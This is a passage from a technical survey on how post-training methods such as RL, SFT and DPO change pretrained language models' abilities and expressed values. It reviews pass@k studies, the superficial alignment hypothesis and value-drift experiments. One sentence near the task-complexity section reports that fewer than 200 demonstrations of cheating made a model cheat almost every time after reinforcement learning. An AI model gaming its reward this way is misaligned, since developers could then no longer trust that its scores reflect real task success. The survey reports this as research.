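To test whether these features caused the improvement, the researchers added the strengthened ones to the untrained model's activity as it wrote. They scored answers both strictly, requiring the right number inside the right tags, and leniently, requiring only the right number.

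| Model | Strict | Lenient | Used the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of training, which was mostly to change how the model presented its answers. Before training, the model often found the right number but left out the tags.

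Du and colleagues then tested whether training let the model solve new problems. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always wrote its most likely token and got right after training. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. This is weaker evidence against training expanding the model's abilities than it sounds, because a single sample from the base model was right 23.5% of the time on average, and 16 samples per problem were enough to solve about 91% of them. Only a few of these problems were near the edge of what the base model could do, so the test had little chance of finding expansion.

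Longer training improved the general 1.5-billion-parameter model further. Its accuracy had levelled off only because the learning rate was falling towards zero. After 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% before any training. Nobody repeated the 64-sample test on this model, so it may or may not have been able to solve the extra problems beforehand.

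A comparison with worked examples also suggests that better presentation doesn't explain all of the gain from reinforcement learning. Putting a few examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised its score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%.

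Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model relies on for arithmetic. Suppressing them cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. In the base model, these features became less active as it generated text, while in the trained model they stayed active. Training seems to have changed how long the model keeps using a skill it already had.

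Two papers from November 2026 report that reinforcement learning changes little inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* finds that it changes the probabilities of outputs but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports that a model's representations stay largely unchanged throughout training, and that the model behaves almost like a linear model around its starting point. This gives some support to the theory of linear softmax policies, which assumes fixed features. But a model with fixed features could still learn to solve new problems, since it can use the same features in a new order.

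### A few decisions the base model would not make

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much reordering a model's candidate next tokens can matter. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers using both the base and trained models. When both models ranked the same token first, the researchers sampled the next token from the base model; otherwise, they used the trained model's top-ranked token. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions.

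| Who writes the answer | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model's choices at those few positions recovered about 90% of the gain. One opening word accounted for 35%, probably because it leads to longer, more careful answers. Most of the rest depended on later choices, and rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect.

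Zhang and colleagues also tested literal sharpening, using a sampling method that raises each response's probability to the fourth power and rescales, so that likely responses become still more likely. On MATH-500 this raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The improvement from reinforcement learning therefore seems to require favouring correct responses over merely likely ones.

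The joint procedure also kept more variety than the trained model alone, solving 67.5% of the AIME problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4%. A model can evidently recover some of the range it loses in reinforcement learning if the base model still makes most of the choices.

A made-up example shows why a few decisions can matter so much. Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each choice to 90%, the whole proof succeeds 12% of the time. The base model often made each correct choice, but a realistic number of samples would almost never have produced the whole proof. Training that only sharpened the model's individual decisions therefore gave it a new ability to complete the proof.

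This kind of gain also appeared at large $k$ in the string puzzles Qu studied. Reinforcement learning raised pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2% for Qwen3-1.7B with 100 combined examples, and from 53.3% to 97.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 300. Lucky guesses can't explain these gains because the checker examined every intermediate string.

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the model can already do. When the model already produces complete solutions fairly often, training mostly makes it do so reliably, and the gain is largest at small $k$. When the model can do each step but seldom combines them into a complete solution, training can expand the range of problems it solves, provided that it samples a few complete solutions during training. A model that can't do some of the steps usually needs other training first. This account fits most of the conflicting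 results, but Qu has not yet shown that testing the steps separately predicts more than counting complete solutions does.

### How much a large k can tell

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess at random, but at very large $k$, both variety and skill raise their scores. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

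Their standard seems to have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct concerns the possessions of 900 residents of a town. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805, when the sum is 905. The final method is sound, but the answer, 73, is right only because the two errors cancel. Such luck can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the curves also cross on coding problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

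A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model with no success in 256 independent attempts could have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 64 attempts, the limit is about 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can work with rates like these, so ordinary training may teach a model to solve a problem that such a test places "beyond the boundary". The same uncertainty applies to problems that a trained model appears to have lost the ability to solve.

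Zhai and colleagues define a model's boundary as the set of problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. Since softmax gives every token some probability, that set includes every problem whose answer fits within the model's output limit, both before and after training. These experiments therefore measure how many samples a model needs to find a solution. By the strict definition, a change from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in ten only amplifies an existing ability, but anyone using the model would call it a new one.

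Counting attempts also doesn't account for their length. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's answers averaged about 6,500 tokens and the base model's about 3,250. The base model could have made about twice as many attempts with the same amount of text, so comparisons at equal $k$ tend to favour a trained model that writes more.

All these studies used problems with checkable answers. Pass@k has no direct equivalent for preferences, because a request for advice has no single correct response to count. Most of the studies used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a limit for current frontier systems, which have solved major open problems in mathematics. A solution like that shows what a trained system can do, but not how much of that ability was already in its base model. Finding that out would require sampling the base model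 on the same problem, which outsiders can't do when a company keeps the model private.

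## How little it takes to adapt a pretrained model

Besides counting attempts, we can find out what later training adds by measuring how little of it is enough. If a thousand examples can turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, most of what the assistant knows must have come from pre-training.

The superficial alignment hypothesis, named by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *LIMA*, holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which of its known formats to use with people. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of later training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Supporters point out how few examples a model needs to adapt, how few of its parameters have to change, and how much a prompt can achieve without changing any.

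### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts with good responses. Most came from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on these examples, with no preference learning, and called the result LIMA. People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

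These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so people preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. DaVinci003 came from a different base model than LIMA, so comparing the two can't show what preference learning would have added to LIMA.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence for the hypothesis. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in live tests the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. A new version trained with 30 added conversations failed on 1 of 46. Thirty examples can hardly have taught a model to converse, so it probably already had the ability and learned from them when to use it. Training was less effective at getting the model to refuse harmful requests. The data included 13 such requests, but LIMA still gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

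Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on increasing amounts of data from question-and-answer sites. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness, and a 16-fold increase in data did not improve the grades.

### Three examples in a prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) adapted pretrained models without changing their weights. They put a description of a helpful and harmless assistant and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all, before each question. OpenAI models then scored the responses to 1,000 instructions on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores.

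| Base model | Plain prompt | With three examples | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

To find out where tuned and base models differ, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7B, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences clustered near the start of answers and in words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

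This is weaker evidence of superficial change than it sounds. In an answer of 200 tokens, the two models would choose differently at about 45 positions, and any of those choices can redirect what follows. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, choices at a few positions accounted for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The base model also receives everything the tuned model has written so far, so if the text begins with an apology, the base model only has to continue a refusal that it might never have started.

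Later tests were less favourable to prompting. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench to compare nine base models, given Lin and colleagues' prompt, with the tuned versions of the same models. The tuned version scored higher every time. The gap was only 0.09 points for Llama-2-70B, which Lin and colleagues had tested, but 2.34 for Llama-3-70B and 2.49 for GPT-4. Much of the gap came from the second turn of the conversation, which the prompt's three examples did not cover. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but its tuned version scored 7.73.

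Zhao and colleagues also found that the prompt mattered less than the sampling settings. When the software always picked the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with them. The tuned version did well under almost any settings. Tuning therefore made good answers dependable, though the base model could already produce them under the right conditions.

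### Thirteen parameters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A common shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix, but this still means millions of new parameters for a model with billions. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the correction with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix $W$ to

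$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, and many layers can share them.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K using GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

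They explain the difference by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A demonstration contains names and turns of phrase that are irrelevant to solving the problem, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of them. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. The GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, with four responses per problem and three passes through the data, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

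The gain from 76% to 91% probably overstates what 26 bytes can do. In a second set of experiments with harder training problems, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 parameters. If the starting scores differ because of test settings, much of the larger gain may come from giving answers in the form the checker expects. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so it had been through a great deal of post-training before the 13 parameters were trained.

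The second set of experiments better shows how much a small update can do. On average across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion, and training 196 produced 87%. But a Qwen model specialised in mathematics got only 29% of its full improvement from 196 parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already have the knowledge and only need to change their style, for example by writing longer answers.

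### What more examples buy

If later training only teaches style, a small number of examples should be enough and more should bring little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with objective scores. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on growing sets of examples for GSM8K mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising along a power law:

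$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The curve therefore gives 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for all 7,500. It can't continue indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, but it does not level off at 1,000. In coding, the gains were much smaller, with ten times as many examples raising the fitted score by only about a tenth.

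They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's answers to those problems better 84.4% of the time. This casts doubt on the plateau that Zhou and colleagues reported, because they also used a language model to judge answers, and a judge that rewards a chatty style could miss a large difference in ability.

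Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They conclude that the models did not acquire all of their capabilities in pre-training. However, they counted errors in single attempts, and the pass@k experiments showed that such counts can't distinguish a new ability from an old one that has become more reliable.

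Their test of new facts is harder to explain under the hypothesis. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pre-training data ended and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each. They then asked questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the most streamed song of 2023. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%. The model could not have learned about these events in pre-training, so fine-tuning can add at least some knowledge.

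A version first trained on multi-step questions improved from 27% to 55%, a gain of 28 points compared with the base model's 25. Raghavendra and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning practice helps a model absorb new facts, but the difference is small. It was larger when the prompt supplied the news event, with the trained version gaining 44 points and the base model 22.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes a middle position in the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Lambert agrees that post-training mostly draws out and amplifies behaviour the base model already has, and compares it to a Formula 1 team that makes its car much faster over a season while keeping the same chassis. But Lambert rejects the word "superficial". A few thousand examples can improve scores on chat tests without improving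 harder skills, while reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on many other reasoning tests. Lambert concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, because the pre-training data may have contained it.

### The length of the shortest program

This disagreement arises partly because the hypothesis does not specify how well a model has to perform or how much training counts as little. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these vague terms with two numbers, a score and a program length.

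They define a task $T$ as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that achieves that score on average:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$, the definition becomes

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

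where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights, which do not count towards its length. A program that solves school word problems from scratch would have to include a way to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. A program that can call on a language model might need only a few worked examples to put in the prompt. The difference between the two lengths measures how much information the model contains about the task.

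In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program that can use a pretrained model is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can find at each program length rather than setting a cut-off for "short".

No algorithm can compute the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. The researchers built programs in three ways, corresponding to the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis:

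- A prompting program stores a few examples and places them before each question.
- A data program stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs.
- An adapter program stores parameter changes from earlier fine-tuning and adds them to the model.

The length includes the Python script but not the standard software libraries it uses. The programs also use the model to compress their text. A token with probability $p$ under the model takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Examples that the model predicts well therefore take up very little space.

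### From 545 bytes to 151 kilobytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured these lengths for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IF-Eval. Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Most programs this short work by prompting, and the prompting script takes up 3,704 bits, which would leave about 650 bits for examples. In translation, a program of about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

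With a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of a small photograph, the largest model reached 78.4% on GSM8K. That program was about 275 times longer than the 545-byte one, but the model scored only six points higher with it. Longer programs brought little further improvement.

Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves are consistent with this account. A few hundred bytes can bring most of the improvement, while the last few points may take far more information than anyone has yet supplied. Whether adaptation counts as superficial then depends on the target score, so continued improvement with more data does not refute the redefined hypothesis.

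### What each stage of training contributes

The same method can compare a model at different stages of its training. A randomly initialised copy of Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K with the best program the researchers found, whereas the pretrained model scored 67.6%. On IF-Eval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The adaptation data therefore helped little with mathematics without pretraining.

The pretrained SmolLM3 needed fairly long programs to reach its best scores, about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IF-Eval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference to the score, so post-training had shortened the necessary program by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Post-training also raised the model's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IF-Eval.

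In the most extreme case, the pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a 6.2-gigabyte program. That is about the size of the model's weights, so the program probably stored a complete fine-tuned copy. The true complexity must be far lower, because a program could produce the same copy by storing the GSM8K training data and repeating the fine-tuning. The researchers put the whole training set at about 30 million bits, or roughly 4 megabytes. They use similar reasoning against a method that stores one bit for every parameter. Adapting the pretrained model to perform well may therefore take megabytes of information rather than the gigabytes this result might suggest.

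It is also unclear how much of the shortening came from preference learning. The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IF-Eval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. They use "pre-training" for the first stage only, so their comparison seems to count a middle stage as part of post-training. For SmolLM3, that stage covered 3.2 trillion tokens. The final Olmo 3 models had also gone through SFT and reinforcement learning, not only preference learning.

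Even so, the framework removes an assumption that both sides had tended to make, that training must add a lot of information to matter. A library with no catalogue may contain the answer to a question, but a reader could take years to find it. A catalogue entry adds almost no text to the library but lets the reader find the book. Post-training could be just as important to a language model while adding very little information to it.

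### Short descriptions and hard searches

Even when a short program can describe a behaviour, it can be very hard for a model to learn that behaviour from feedback on its own responses. For example, a response that a model gives once in a million attempts takes only about 20 bits to store, because $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000\approx 20$, but reinforcement learning has to find it by sampling.

A short program is also poor evidence that the model had the ability all along, because the model can learn a great deal from the computation the program runs. Task complexity counts a program's length but not its running time, so a short program could run GRPO for weeks. For example, a program that generates letter-replacement puzzles like Abdulsalam and colleagues', checks the answers and trains the model might need only a few kilobytes. Yet this kind of training taught their model shortcuts that were not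 in its pre-training data.

Most of the evidence on the hypothesis comes from supervised examples. Zhou and colleagues used no preference data, Raghavendra and colleagues studied only SFT, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues built no programs that trained on comparisons. Preference judgements probably contain little information too. Ranking four responses conveys at most 4.6 bits, and ranking nine conveys at most 18.5. The rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would therefore fit in 19 to 76 kilobytes, not counting the text of the prompts and responses.

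Comparisons and demonstrations provide different kinds of information. A demonstration can state a fact that was missing from the pre-training data, such as who had the most streamed song of 2023. A comparison between two of the model's own guesses can teach it the right name only if one of the guesses contains it.

A small amount of information can also change a model's behaviour in important ways. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 out of 5 for safety with a plain prompt and 4.96 with Lin and colleagues' three examples and short description. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 200 demonstrations of cheating were enough for one model to cheat almost every time after reinforcement learning. Swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels throughout a DPO dataset would add only a few characters to the training program, but the model would then learn to favour the responses people disliked.

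## At which stage of training expressed values change

Models also take positions on questions with no correct answer, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. Several groups that tracked these positions, and related safety behaviour, through the stages of training mostly find that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes them most and that later training on feedback changes them less. If this holds generally, preference learning makes only limited changes to values that an earlier stage has set.

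### Measuring a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models: the 3 and 8 billion parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3. At intervals throughout post-training, they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries.

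Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The model's position on a topic $T$ is the average of these estimates:

$$v_\theta(T)_s=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big]$$

Here $s$ is one of the three stances, $\mathcal{X}_T$ is the set of questions on the topic, and $p$ is GPT-4o's estimate for answer $y$ to question $x$. The drift magnitude is the change in this average between two points in training. If support for immigration rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the drift magnitude is +0.15. The drift time is the fraction of a training stage that passes before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest value.

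GPT-4o's labels seem reliable overall. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

### What supervised fine-tuning changed

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model separately on two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. The table shows how far each dataset moved the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

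| Topic | WildChat: support | neutral | oppose | Alpaca: support | neutral | oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Immigration | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Climate action | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.17 | +0.48 | −0.31 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Training on WildChat made the model more neutral on every topic, while training on Alpaca more often made it supportive. These shifts match the data, in which 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions.

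Most of the change in expressed values came early in training. When the Llama model was trained on WildChat, its neutrality on immigration had nearly peaked by the first saved checkpoint, about 9% of the way through. That checkpoint came after 500 steps of 128 examples each, or 64,000 conversations, which is still far more data than the 1,000 examples used to train LIMA.

On abortion, the probability of support fell by 0.30 and the probability of opposition by 0.43, so the base model must have started with at least those probabilities. It argued for both sides, depending on the question and the sample, and training on WildChat mostly taught it to stop arguing for either. Several sample answers from WildChat-trained models open by disclaiming personal opinions. Learning that disclaimer greatly changes the position the model expresses, but it seems to change the model's manner of answering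 more than its values.

### Preference learning on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The second contains comparisons of how helpful and harmless different replies are. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. Its loss on a pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

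where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. In SimPO, $\beta$ only scales the scores and doesn't penalise departure from another model.

They conclude that preference learning caused "minimal to no value drift". That fits most of their results, but in one case SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. This was about as large as the effect of SFT, which had not changed any stance on climate by more than 0.29 in any of the four models.

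They attribute the generally small effect to the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets expressing similar values. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style, so training on them does little to change the model's position. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a comparable overlap in refusals, which made up about 72–73% of both preferred and rejected responses in its data. The labels are also noisy. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a reward score agreed with the stated preference in only 70–80% of pairs from UltraFeedback and three other datasets. That noise concerns general quality rather than values, but it can weaken any signal about values in the pairs.

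Low contrast can still produce a large effect. Suppose 32% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones support a policy, and the responses differ in no other way. By Pan and colleagues' formula, fully optimised DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would move a model that starts at 50% support to 72%. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, but a slight imbalance could still matter in a long training run.

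### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of strongly contrasting response pairs. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a large Qwen model write two responses to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting response as preferred in one set of runs and the opposing response as preferred in the other.

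When the data favoured support for immigration, PPO left support unchanged in the Llama model trained on WildChat, while SimPO raised it by 0.15 and DPO by 0.53. When the data favoured opposition, the appendix shows that DPO raised opposition by 0.46 and lowered support by 0.06. The paper's main text labels the 0.46 as support.

The numbers below are averages of the appendix's figures over all 11 topics. Each is the change in the stance that the data favoured.

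| Starting policy | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| After Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| After Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

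The topic labels add some noise to these averages. For example, the responses meant to oppose "family and relationship values" defended traditional families, which a judge could reasonably count as support. Training the Llama model with DPO to prefer these responses raised support by 0.18 and opposition by 0.20.

### Can DPO reverse an unlikely stance?

Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens a stance the model already tends to take but only partly shifts it towards an unlikely one. This fits the Qwen results but not the Llama results. DPO raised the Llama model's probability of opposing abortion by 0.90, so it must have gone from at most 0.10 to at least 0.90. This completely reversed the model's stance but didn't create a new one, because the base model had opposed abortion with a probability of at least 0.43 before training on WildChat suppressed that stance.

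A partial shift does not necessarily mean that DPO had a weaker effect on the odds. Under the reweighting formula, equal rewards multiply the odds of two stances by equal factors. Suppose the model supported immigration 40% of the time and opposed it 5% of the time. Multiplying the odds of either stance by 20 would raise support to 93% or opposition to 51%, gains of 53 and 46 points. Bhatia and colleagues measured these gains, but the starting percentages here are made up.

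Another explanation they offer is that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference policy already assigns a high probability to the preferred response. But at the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, however likely its responses are.

Their account of $\beta$ is also hard to reconcile with the DPO loss. For PPO, they write that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, which is the standard reading. For DPO, they write that a *smaller* $\beta$ does so, and report that their own runs confirm it. But reaching a loss of 0.05 on a pair requires a gap of 30 between the two log-ratios when $\beta$ is 0.1 and a gap of only 6 when $\beta$ is 0.5, so a smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to move further from the reference.

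A short run could show the opposite pattern, because the first gradients are proportional to $\beta$. However, the optimisers most researchers use largely cancel out differences in gradient size. The sentence about DPO may have the direction reversed, so choosing a value of $\beta$ based on it would be risky.

### Why PPO barely moved

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, but the penalty seems too weak to explain it alone. Raising the probability of a stance from 5% to 95% can require as little as 2.65 units of KL divergence. At their setting of $\beta=0.05$, the penalty for that change is 0.13 units of reward, and a reward model trained on openly opposed responses would probably separate them by more than that. Lowering $\beta$ did allow larger changes, so the penalty had some effect.

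The learning rate is another possible reason. The researchers used a rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. They took these settings from earlier recipes, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare typical practice, but it means the differences between the columns in the table can't be attributed to the algorithms alone.

Neither the penalty nor the learning rate explains the results after training on Alpaca. With the same listed settings, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36, more than DPO did, and by 0.54 on economic and social policy. This contradicts the paper's general claim that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT. However, these figures may be wrong, because the appendix prints exactly the same drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, and at least one set is probably a copying error.

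If the figures are right for either model, the starting policy made a large difference to PPO. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the Alpaca model usually takes a side, so its responses resemble those in the synthetic pairs and the reward model can rank them well. The WildChat model mostly disclaims any opinion. The reward model was trained on no comparisons between a disclaimer and an argument, so its scores for such responses may have given PPO little useful direction.

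### Starting from a fixed opinion

A more direct way to test the effect of the starting policy is to give models different opinions and then train them all the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did this with American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. They used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers ranged from always Republican to almost always Democratic. They then trained each version again on eleven mixtures of the two parties' answers.

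A second round of SFT largely erased the model's starting opinion. Whatever that opinion was, the model became evenly divided when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. DPO preserved much more of the starting opinion. With DPO, balanced data left each model close to where it began, and a model with extreme opinions became neutral only when a clear majority of the new examples favoured the other side.

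This difference follows from the loss functions. The SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the data, whatever policy it started from. In a balanced DPO dataset, each party's answers are preferred as often as they are rejected, so the preferences cancel out and the best policy is the reference policy.

Some models trained with reinforcement learning, using GRPO, also could not reach an even balance with any mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little to learn from when nearly all of a model's samples choose the same answer. The same search problem prevents models from learning rare solutions in mathematics, and here it makes an opinion hard to change.

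An opinion that later training has reversed may also be easy to restore. Liu and colleagues trained models in two stages, then scaled down the weight changes from the second stage and counted how many answers switched to the other party's position. When the second stage had reversed the first, 48–59% of answers switched, compared with 0–1% when both stages favoured the same party. Some of this gap is expected, since undoing part of the second stage moves the model back towards the first. But further fine-tuning on the other party's answers also switched more answers in models whose opinions had been reversed (35–37%) than in models trained towards the same party twice (20–26%).

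These models chose from numbered options, and the main tests reworded questions from their training. On questions outside the training data, their opinions moved in the same direction but by less. The results are therefore better evidence of how training changes the models' stated answers than of their general outlook.

### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

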